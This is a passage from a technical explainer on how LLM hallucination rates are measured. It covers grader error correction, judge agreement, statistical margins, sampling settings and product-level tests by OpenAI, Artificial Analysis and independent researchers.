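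*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a different task, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97. The researchers then corrected its results on 65,704 pairs. Their confidence intervals account for sampling error in the calibration set, which matters because three errors in 94 are compatible with a long-run error rate of about 1% to 9%.

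When the hallucination rate is low, that uncertainty can be larger than the rate itself. If a grader passes 190 of 200 sound answers in a calibration set, its specificity is probably between 92% and 98%. With an observed rate of 6.7% and a sensitivity of 90%, the corrected rate is 5.3% if specificity is 98% and −1.6% if it is 92%. The true rate cannot be negative, so the data are consistent with any rate from zero to about 5%.

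*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when s + t is close to 1, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. On FaithBench's difficult summaries, Vectara's HHEM-2.1 had a balanced accuracy of 55%. Since balanced accuracy is the average of s and t, s + t − 1 was only 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate would move the corrected rate by ten points. If s + t equals 1, the grader flags sound and hallucinated answers at the same rate, so its labels contain no information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires a judge that does better than chance.

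An observed rate of 0% is particularly hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that a judge of conversations with AI agents that carry out transactions caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. A reader who knows only that such a judge found no failures can't put any limit on the true rate. If the judge's sensitivity per response were 0.2, no flags in 1,000 responses would suggest a true rate below about 1.5%. But the paper warns against combining its sensitivity estimate with the observed rate, because the first was measured by kind of failure and the second by conversation turn. For the same reason, a tester shouldn't use a grader's sensitivity to single false claims to correct a response-level rate.

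Finally, the correction assumes that s and t are the same for the answers being corrected as for those used in calibration. In Valjakka and colleagues' counts, GPT-5 mini with the factual prompt passed 94% of Gemma-2-9B's sound answers but only 78% of Mistral-7B's. It flagged 54% of Mistral's answers, close to the annotator's 51%. A tester who calibrated the grader on Gemma's answers and then corrected Mistral's rate would get 63%, which is further from the annotator's figure than the uncorrected rate. Calibrating separately for each model avoids this but requires more human labels.

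### A judge checked by the subject of a biography

A calibration set is only as reliable as its human labels. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, reduced doubts about the labels by checking claims about his own life. He asked roughly 30 models to write his biography and marked the false claims, such as a birth year of 1978 instead of 1981. He then gave five language models the biographies and a list of all the false claims he had found, and asked which of those claims each biography contained.

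He scored the judges by precision, the share of their flags that were right, and recall (also called sensitivity), the share of the false claims they found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a precision of 0.987 and a recall of 0.875, for an F1 of 0.93.

The last column of the table is recall divided by precision, which gives the number of claims a judge flagged, as a percentage of the number it should have flagged.

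| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flags as a share of real false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 128% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 135% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 134% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash missed over 40% of the false claims, but its total was closest to the true number because its false alarms nearly offset its misses. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out on other texts. F1 also can't replace specificity in the correction formula, because it doesn't count the sound claims that a judge correctly passes.

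The F1 of 0.93 was measured on an easier task than most graders perform. The judges were given a list of the falsehoods, and Monperrus notes that this method cannot detect new ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made four false claims when it wrote his biography, including an invented research post at McGill University, so its success as a judge shows that it could match claims to a list, not that it had accurate information about his life. The labels also come from a single person, and the texts are all about one person.

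### Several judges on the same answers

When nobody has labelled the answers, testers sometimes compare judges with each other. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They trained one version of the coach from IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and another from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and had five judges flag hallucinations in 200 responses from each version.

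| Judge | Granite-based coach | Qwen-based coach |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.5% | 14% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% |

A developer who used only GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge would conclude that the Qwen-based coach was much worse, but with the other four judges, the differences were too small to rule out chance. Eleven of that coach's 200 responses broke off early, too few to explain a gap of 17.5 percentage points. No dental hygiene expert graded the responses, so the judge with the highest rate could still be the most accurate.

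The two commercial judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave the same label to 80.5% of the responses. This is less impressive than it looks, since two judges that pass most answers will often agree by chance. Claude flagged about 17% of all 400 responses and GPT about 30%, so judges flagging at random at those rates would agree 63% of the time. Kappa is

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

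which here is (0.805 − 0.63)/0.37, or about 0.47.

Agreement is higher in other comparisons, partly because of how the researchers calculated it. In *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), three models judged answers to questions about aerial and satellite images. The kappas for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max were above 0.80, but the researchers compared each judge with the other two only on answers where those two agreed, which leaves out many of the difficult cases.

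A panel of judges may not do better than its best member. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three LLM judges on a safety rubric for replies to users showing signs of psychosis, not on hallucination. Gemini's kappa with the human consensus was 0.75, Qwen's was 0.68 and Kimi's was 0.56, while the majority vote of all three scored 0.74. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time, but real judges can make the same mistakes.

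### Whether judges favour their own family

A judge that is too harsh on every model may still rank them correctly, but one that is lenient towards models from its own company could change the order. DeShong and colleagues cite research in which language models recognised and preferred their own writing, and later research that linked this preference to how familiar the text was to the judge.

Their own test found no such preference. If the Qwen judge favoured the Qwen-based coach, it should have flagged that coach less often, relative to the Granite-based one, than a neutral judge did. But it flagged the Qwen-based coach 3 percentage points more often than the Granite-based one, and Gemma, the neutral judge, flagged it 2.5 points more often. The half-point difference is in the opposite direction to favouritism, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −6.5 to +7.5 points, so the test could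 have missed a preference of several points. The result for the Granite judge was similarly uncertain.

Valjakka and colleagues also included two models that judged their own answers. With the factual prompt, Gemma-2-9B missed 33% of its own hallucinations, 28% of Llama-3-8B's and 40% of Mistral-7B's. Llama-3-8B missed 63% of its own, 51% of Gemma's and 76% of Mistral's. Both therefore missed Mistral's hallucinations more often than their own. The three models made different mistakes, some of which may have been easier to catch, so Valjakka and colleagues don't treat these results as evidence that self-judging is unbiased.

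Artificial Analysis tries to reduce judges' bias towards models from their own family in its test of long office projects. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it draws the judges from panels of three models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only one of the three decides each check or comparison, so any bias is spread across companies, but two judges can't outvote the third. AA-Omniscience, by contrast, uses a single grader.

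### The changing graders of AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview as the first AA-Omniscience grader because it matched human grading better than gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B or GPT-5 did. They don't report how often it agreed with the human labels, or its sensitivity and specificity, so readers can't correct the published rates for grader error. Gemini 3 Flash Preview replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview as the grader in the first half of 2026.

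The grader changed again on 6 August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at medium effort, would grade AA-Omniscience and two other tests. The company said it chose Luna for its strong agreement with human judgment but again gave no figure for that agreement.

AA-Omniscience was therefore affected, but Artificial Analysis didn't publish how much the benchmark's hallucination rates changed. It reported only the change in its Intelligence Index, an average of many tests. Most models' index scores changed by less than one point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

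Those small movements are weak evidence about hallucination rates. The AA hallucination rate made up only 4% of the Index at the time, so if nothing else had changed, a model's rate would have had to change by 25 percentage points to move its Index score by one point. The accuracy component, the other regraded tests, and a new version of a banking test introduced on the same day could also have offset a change in the rate. The effect may well have been small, but showing that would require grading one set of stored answers with both grader models and publishing the two rates.

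Version 1.1 followed in October, with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, some of them new or corrected. The difference between a rate from November 2025 and one from November 2026 therefore reflects two changes of grader and a change of questions, as well as the difference between the models.

The switch to an OpenAI grader offers a rough check for favouritism. In March 2026, when a Google model was the grader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the two highest net scores on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. In November, with Luna as the grader, a Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, still led. This is weak evidence because the models and questions had changed by then, but it gives no sign that Google's lead depended on a Google grader.

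## Sampling settings and statistical uncertainty

Even with a perfect grader, a measured hallucination rate would depend partly on chance. Suppose Ruth tests a model on 1,000 questions and it gets half of them wrong. Paul could get a different figure because he picked another 1,000 questions, or because he asked the same ones and the model happened to answer some differently.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of variation. He treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger set. For a given model, each question has its own probability x of producing a hallucination. The variance of a single result is the variance of x across questions plus the average of x(1 − x), which comes from the randomness of the answers.

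Two extreme models show the difference between repeating a test on the same questions and drawing new ones. Model A hallucinates on the same half of the questions every time, while Model B has a 50% chance of hallucinating on every question. Repeating the test with the same 1,000 questions leaves A's rate unchanged and typically moves B's by a point or two. With new questions, both rates vary by the same amount. Repeating a test on the same questions therefore reveals only part of the uncertainty, and none of it for Model A.

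### The margin of error

Score each response 1 if it is a hallucination and 0 if it is not. If the true rate is r, the variance of one score is r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r², which simplifies to r(1 − r). The average of n independent scores has 1/n of that variance, and its standard error is the square root:

SE = √(r(1 − r)/n).

The observed rate will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate in about 95% of tests. The formula needs only one answer per question, and it accounts for both sources of variation without separating them.

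| | Items | Rate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 50% | ±1.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 50% | ±3.1 |
| Vectara's new documents | 7,700 | 10% | ±0.7 |
| Vectara's original documents | 1,000 | 1% | ±0.6 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. Results for a single topic are much less precise than the overall rate. AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 42 topics with an average of about 71 questions each, so a rate of 50% on one topic has a margin of about 12 points.

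The formula works badly for very low rates. If a model hallucinates in 2 of 1,000 summaries, the formula gives a range from −0.1% to 0.5%. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a standard author checklist with a warning against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values such as negative error rates. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from about 0.05% to 0.7% in this example.

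GPT-6 Astra's published hallucination rate briefly changed from 4.2% to 2%. By the same arithmetic, if each figure came from one run over the same items, randomness in the answers could plausibly explain the change only if the test had fewer than about 480 items. For the change in GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, the limit is about 940 items.

### Comparing models on the same questions

If two models answer different questions, the variance of the gap between their rates is the sum of the two variances. If they answer the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question, and questions that are hard for both models no longer add noise. Miller gives the standard error of the gap as

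√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ·SE_A·SE_B),

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. The more the models agree about which questions are hard, the smaller the error.

Suppose Model A gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and Model B gets 270 wrong. The gap is 3 points, but if we treat the results as separate samples, the margin of error is 4 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Now suppose both models got the same 240 questions wrong, so that only A failed on 60 questions and only B failed on 30. The margin of error then falls to 1.9 points, which is small enough to distinguish the models. If they had shared only 120 failures, the margin would be 3.6 points and the result would still be unclear.

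Readers can rarely do this calculation themselves, because it requires each model's result on every question and most testers publish only totals. Miller therefore recommends that testers publish the paired differences, with their standard errors and correlations.

Miller also calculates that a tester needs about 969 questions to detect a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This assumes a correlation of 0.5 and no randomness in the answers. If the tester takes one random answer per question and the answers vary as much as in another of Miller's examples, the tester can reliably detect only a gap of about 6 points with 969 questions, and would need nearly 3,900 to detect a gap of 3 points.

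Vectara's original leaderboard used too few summaries to support the distinctions people drew from it. In August 2025 each model's rate came from 831 summaries, so a single summary changed the rate by 0.12 percentage points. A model with a rate of 1.0% had hallucinated in 8 summaries, and a model with 1.4% in 12. Treated separately, the two rates have 95% margins of error of 0.7 and 0.8 points, which are larger than the 0.4-point gap between them.

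Pairing the results by article still doesn't show a statistically significant difference. The evidence for a ranking would be strongest if the second model failed on all 8 of the articles where the first failed, plus 4 more. Only those 4 articles would then distinguish the models. If the models were equally reliable, each of the 4 would be equally likely to count against either model, and the chance that all 4 would count against the same model would be one in eight. At least 6 such articles, a gap of 0.7 percentage points, are needed to bring that chance below the usual 5% threshold. A gap of a few tenths of a point could therefore never be statistically significant at that threshold.

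More than 40 models on that leaderboard had hallucination rates below 2.9%, which corresponds to about 24 hallucinated summaries. There were more models than possible counts, so some must have tied exactly.

### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes that each question is drawn independently, but many tests draw questions in groups. The Tow Center tested each AI search tool on ten excerpts from each of 20 publishers. If a publisher's website blocks a tool, the tool may fail on all ten excerpts for the same reason. The ten results would then contain little more information than one.

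If the questions come in equal groups of m, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between results in the same group. The table applies this formula to Perplexity, which had an error rate of 37% on 200 excerpts.

| Correlation within a publisher | Equivalent independent excerpts | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±6.7 |
| 0.3 | 54 | ±12.9 |
| 1 | 20 | ±21.2 |

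These margins apply if the 20 publishers represent news sites in general. Someone interested only in those 20 could ignore the variation between them.

When groups of questions differ in size, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how much results within each group vary together. He calculated it for Anthropic models on three existing tests, none of which measures hallucination. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, it raised the error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only about 10%.

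Even one large group of related questions, such as SimpleQA's 119 about Colombian municipalities, can widen the margin of error. In the extreme case where a model gets all 119 right or all 119 wrong, and every other question is independent, the margin at a rate of 50% rises from 1.5 points to 3.1. This is another reason for Google's decision to remove repetitive questions.

### Temperature and repeated answers

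A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The temperature setting controls how closely the choice of token follows those probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token with its assigned probability. Lower temperatures shift the choice towards more likely tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Formally, a temperature of T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

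Suppose a model is asked about the year of Marrowby Bridge and gives the correct answer, 1932, a probability of 60% and 1931 a probability of 40%. It gives the wrong year in 40% of runs at a temperature of 1, in about 34% at 0.6, and in none at 0. If the probabilities were reversed, it would be wrong every time at a temperature of 0. Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent, but the model may then repeat the same hallucination.

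Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduces its share of wrong answers from 33% to 25%, although the model itself is unchanged. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and two thirds, the same adjustment would raise the share from 67% to 75%.

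These figures are calculated, not measured. OpenAI found that the more often a model repeats an answer to a SimpleQA question, the more likely that answer is to be correct. This suggests that lower temperatures should usually improve accuracy on short questions, but it doesn't show by how much.

Even at a temperature of 0, a model on a company's servers may give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits of a sum. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. The company may also change its hardware or software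 between runs.

A better way to reduce noise is to ask each question several times and average the results. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and collecting K answers per question reduces the variance to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its value with one answer.

| Answers per question | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 |
| 2 | ±2.5 |
| 4 | ±2.2 |
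| 10 | ±2.0 |
| Unlimited | ±1.8 |

The first few repeats provide most of the benefit, because repeats cannot remove the variation due to the choice of questions. A tester who treated ten answers to each of 1,000 questions as 10,000 independent results would report a margin of error of 1.0 point, half the correct one.

Repeats also show whether a model hallucinates on the same questions each time. Two models might each hallucinate in 10% of answers, one always on the same questions and the other at random. Over five attempts at each question, the first would hallucinate at least once on 10% of the questions and the second on 41%. Artificial Analysis uses a similar idea in a data analysis test, giving a model credit for a question only if all five of its attempts are correct.

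### Artificial Analysis's case for a single run

Artificial Analysis repeats several of its smaller tests three or five times but runs AA-Omniscience only once. Jackson and colleagues justified the single run for the original 6,000 questions by running the test ten times on a sample of models. The standard deviation of each model's net score was below 0.005.

The paper doesn't specify the scale for its limit on the net score. If the limit used the published scale, where changing one wrong answer to a declined one moves the score by 0.017, the ten runs would have had to be almost identical to meet it. The paper probably measured the score from −1 to 1, which makes the limit 0.5 points on the published scale.

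That is good evidence that random answers don't change the score much, but the ten runs all used the same questions. If c and i are the shares of correct and incorrect answers, the standard error of the net score due to both sources of variation is

100 × √((c + i − (c − i)²)/n).

For Claude 4.1 Opus, which got 36% right and about 31% wrong, this gives 1.1 points, or a 95% margin of about 2.1. A standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs would account for less than a quarter of the variance. The rest comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the same test ten times cannot measure that part, or reveal an error that affects every run, such as a wrong reference answer or a consistently harsh grader.

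Version 1.1 has half as many questions and still runs each model once. By the same formula, Claude Fable 5.1's net score of 46 has a margin of error of about 3 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Assuming a similar margin for Opus, even a paired comparison would separate the two only if the correlation between their scores were above about 0.77. Gemini 4 Carbon's 8-point lead over Fable is clear without pairing.

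The AA hallucination rate loses further precision because it excludes the questions that a model answers correctly. Fable's rate of 69% is based on the remaining 960 or so of the 3,000 questions and has a margin of error of about 2.9 points. As models learn more, the denominator shrinks and the rate becomes harder to measure precisely.

Artificial Analysis also varies the temperature between models. It uses 0 for models that don't reason before answering and 0.6 for those that do, unless the developer recommends another value. This is a sensible way to test models as their developers intend, but a gap between two models' scores may be partly due to different settings.

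### Reasoning effort

Changing a model's reasoning effort can change its true hallucination rate, so averaging more answers won't remove the effect. Artificial Analysis lists different effort settings as separate entries. Opus 5.5 ranked third for accuracy, with 66%, at the "xhigh" setting and second for net score, with 48, at the higher "max" setting.

If those rankings cover every entry, they bound the AA hallucination rate at each setting. At xhigh, Opus's net score was no higher than Fable's 46, so it answered at least 20% of the questions wrongly. It didn't get 34% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate was at least 20/34, or 59%. At max, its accuracy was no higher than 66%, so it answered at most 18% wrongly, and its hallucination rate was at most 53%. With more effort, Opus therefore had a lower hallucination rate but no gain in accuracy. Rounding could make the gap much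 smaller, and a difference of about two points in net score could be chance. Fable's accuracy was similarly close at the two settings, 68% at max and 67% at xhigh.

GPT-5.2's results on HalluHard's legal questions without search show a larger effect. The hallucination rate fell by 17.6 points between no reasoning and low effort, then rose by 4.7 points between low and medium. Each rate comes from up to 1,500 claims, which would give the rise a margin of error of 3.3 points if the claims were independent. But each conversation supplies up to 15 claims, and a correlation of only 0.1 between claims from the same conversation would widen the margin to 5.1 points, more than the rise. The 17.6-point fall would still far exceed its margin.

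Raising the reasoning effort can increase or decrease a model's hallucination rate. With more time, a model may decline a question it can't answer correctly, or it may arrive at a guess that it would otherwise not have made. A rate reported for "GPT-5.2" is therefore incomplete without the effort setting.

Reporting the best result from several settings biases a hallucination rate downward. Suppose the effort setting had no effect on a model's rate, and the rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The lowest of four independent runs would, on average, be about 0.5 points below the true rate. Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's disclaimer about maximum scores whether Astra's hallucination rate has this bias.

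### What a published percentage should state

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions, the number of groups and the standard error alongside each score. The checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* also asks authors to specify which sources of variation their error bars include, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. For a hallucination rate, a reader needs these details:

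- the number of correct, partly correct, wrong and declined responses, and the formula that turns them into a rate
- the test's name and version, the number of items, and how many share a source or subject
- the exact model version, the date, the prompt, and any search or other tools
- the temperature, the reasoning effort, and whether another model answered when the first one refused
- the number of answers per question, and whether the rate is their average or the best of them
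- the grader's version and its error rates against human labels
- a 95% interval that allows for groups of related questions
- for any claim that one model is better than another, the paired difference and its interval.

Dates and version numbers matter even when nobody has run the model again. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its graders in August, it applied the change to all the results on its site, so a figure copied in July might no longer match the current one under the same name.

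A complete statement of a result can still be short, as in this example for an invented model: "On 12 October 2026, Model X 2.1 (high effort, temperature 0.6, no search) answered 680 of 1,000 questions correctly, got 220 wrong and declined 100, with one answer per question. The wrong-answer share was 22%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 25% after allowing for questions from the same source." The statement could link to the prompt, the questions' sources and the grader's error rates.

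## Measuring products in use: real prompts, web search and changing versions

Chatbot users usually can't see which model version, full prompt or settings produced an answer. A product such as ChatGPT combines one or more models with other software, and each part can affect how often users get false answers.

### What a product adds to a model

Suppose Ruth and Paul ask the same chatbot when Marrowby Bridge opened. The company begins each conversation with a system prompt, instructions that users don't normally see, which may tell the model to keep answers short or admit uncertainty. The product may search the web for Ruth but answer Paul from memory. It may also store details from earlier chats, so if Paul once wrongly said that the bridge opened in 1931, it could repeat his mistake to him but not to Ruth.

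The two may not get the same model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the GPT-5 that launched in ChatGPT in August 2025 was a system of several models. A router sent each message to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on factors such as how difficult the question was and whether the user had asked for careful thought. Smaller versions took over after a user reached a usage limit. The table gives OpenAI's SimpleQA results, without web search, for three of these models. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

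| | Correct | Wrong-answer share | Declined | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| gpt-5-main (fast) | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

If Ruth asked the reasoning model 1,000 such questions and reached her limit halfway through, the share of wrong answers would fall from about 40% in the first half to 26% in the second. The product would seem to hallucinate less, but it would also give fewer than half as many correct answers.

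Developers usually avoid these complications by testing models outside the product. OpenAI ran the tests reported on its GPT-6 Astra launch page in a research environment or through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's answers may differ slightly because of the product's system prompts and tools.

### OpenAI's test on ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI also measured GPT-5's errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. A language model with web access extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for minor and major errors. The table combines the results in the system card chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* with a rough calculation of the number of incorrect claims.

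| | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 112 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 101 |

The first column counts errors of any size, but the second counts only responses with at least one major error. The response-level rate for gpt-5-thinking would be much higher if it included minor errors. If its 34 incorrect claims were spread at random over 100 responses, about 29 responses would contain at least one. The actual number could be lower, because errors tend to cluster.

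The two measures are easy to confuse. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* gave gpt-5-main's hallucination rate as "26% smaller than GPT-4o (11.6% vs 20.6%)". The 26% is the reduction in incorrect claims, but the figures in brackets are the shares of responses with a major error, which fell by 44%.

OpenAI checked the grader by having people judge the claims it had extracted. The people agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI was judging its own grader.

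The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with the low error rates. If the grader flagged at least as many claims as the people did, 25% disagreement means it flagged at least 12.5% of them, and a figure that low is possible only if the grader and the people never flagged the same claim. Even this minimum is nearly three times the error rate for gpt-5-thinking. The claims used for the check probably contained more errors than usual, in which case the 75% doesn't show how accurate the grader was on ordinary responses.

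According to Aigazine, OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.2 gave the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, an incorrect-claim rate of 1.1%, with a major error in 7.3% of responses. The incorrect-claim rate is about a quarter of the August 2025 figure, but the share of responses with a major error is about 50% higher. If responses still contained about 7.5 claims each, a rate of 1.1% would mean about 8 incorrect claims per 100 responses. To reach 7.3%, nearly all of those would have to be major errors, each in a different response. A change in the prompts, the grader or the way it split responses into claims seems a more likely explanation than a change in the model alone.

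### Browsing on and off

OpenAI also used prompts from LongFact and FActScore, the two public tests of long answers described earlier. One o3 model listed the claims in each response. Another, with web access, checked them in batches of ten and marked each claim true, false or unsure. The table gives the claim-level rates from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

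| | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | o3, browsing on | o3, browsing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, broad concepts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| LongFact, specific people, places and things | 0.8% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| FActScore biographies | 1.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 24.2% |

Browsing made the most difference to the biographies, which depend on details that a model may not have retained from training. ChatGPT browses by default, but OpenAI notes that many requests through its API don't use browsing. A company that builds its own chatbot on the API could therefore get a much higher error rate from the same model than ChatGPT's users do. Academic references are also less accurate without browsing. Human Progress quotes a researcher, Asai, who found that GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong offline.

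With browsing on, at most 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect on the public tests, compared with 4.5% on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. The measured rate may be higher in ordinary use partly because LongFact and FActScore ask mainly about subjects with plenty of online coverage, whereas ChatGPT's users may ask about local matters, recent events or their own circumstances. Differences between the graders may also explain part of the gap.

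### Why flagged conversations give higher rates

OpenAI's 2026 documents rely more on difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models it put into ChatGPT that August, uses three sets. The first represents conversations that depend heavily on facts, the second contains conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were about 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default, on all three. As with the Astra test, OpenAI doesn't present these as production rates. The response-level measure now counts any factual error, not only major ones, so it isn't comparable with the 4.8% from 2025.

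Flagged conversations give higher rates because questions that caused one error are more likely than average to cause another. Suppose 10% of users' questions are hard, and a model gets 40% of the hard ones and 2% of the others wrong. Its error rate on a random sample is 5.8%. If users flag a random selection of the errors, about 69% of the flagged questions will be hard. If the same model answers those questions again, it will get about 28% wrong, almost five times its rate on the random sample.

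Users can flag only the errors they notice, so flagged errors aren't a random sample. A user might flag a wrong date for a bridge in their own town but miss one for a bridge abroad. A set of flagged errors may therefore leave out the plausible mistakes that are most likely to mislead people.

The choice of conversations can also favour new models. For both GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI reports how often the model makes any error in a flagged conversation and how often it repeats the error the user flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. If some of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.5, that model would be at a disadvantage, especially on the second measure. A new model can also avoid the flagged error but make a different one.

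OpenAI found that Astra made fewer errors than Sol on both measures, particularly at the lowest reasoning settings. People who use those settings may therefore see more improvement than a comparison at maximum effort would suggest.

A random sample avoids these selection effects. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI takes random points in past ChatGPT conversations, removes everything after the user's message, and has an unreleased model write the next response. A grader counts the failures to produce a forecast, which the researchers check after release by using the same grader on real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

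They compared this method with OpenAI's usual sets of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12. The difficult prompts did so in 7, about as often as guessing. These cases concerned disallowed content, not factual errors, but they are a reason to doubt that improvement on flagged conversations always means improvement in ordinary use.

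For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming no change from the previous model. The sample was not fully representative because it left out business accounts, API requests, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. Someone who mainly uploads contracts for ChatGPT to summarise would therefore learn little from the results.

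OpenAI used the method to forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior and described the predicted rate of "fabricated facts" as very low. It acknowledged that the judge for this category was less precise, so more of its flags would be wrong. The forecast is among the alignment results, which OpenAI obtains by judging the model's written reasoning. The rate probably covers cases where the reasoning shows that the model made something up, not every unintentional error, so it isn't an update of the 4.5%.

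Anthropic has published results on fixed question sets. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page about Anthropic's document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% of AA-Omniscience correctly. On Google's ECLeKTic, which draws on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them, the model got 12.1% of questions wrong across 12 languages. Google DeepMind's FACTS suite also uses fixed questions, which are easier for others to reuse than private conversations.

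### Independent tests of products

The best-known independent test of commercial products covered legal research tools. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University put more than 200 questions to three tools that search legal documents before answering. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool on about 33%. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of the questions, so hallucinations made up over 40% of its complete responses.

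The first version of the study tested Thomson Reuters's Practical Law tool but not its Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters objected that lawyers weren't meant to use Practical Law for such questions. The researchers replied that the company had denied them access to the Westlaw tool. It later granted access, and they added the 33% result. Thomson Reuters then said that its own tests, based on how customers used the product, had found about 90% accuracy. LexisNexis said that its promise of freedom from hallucinations applied to linked citations, not to every statement in an answer.

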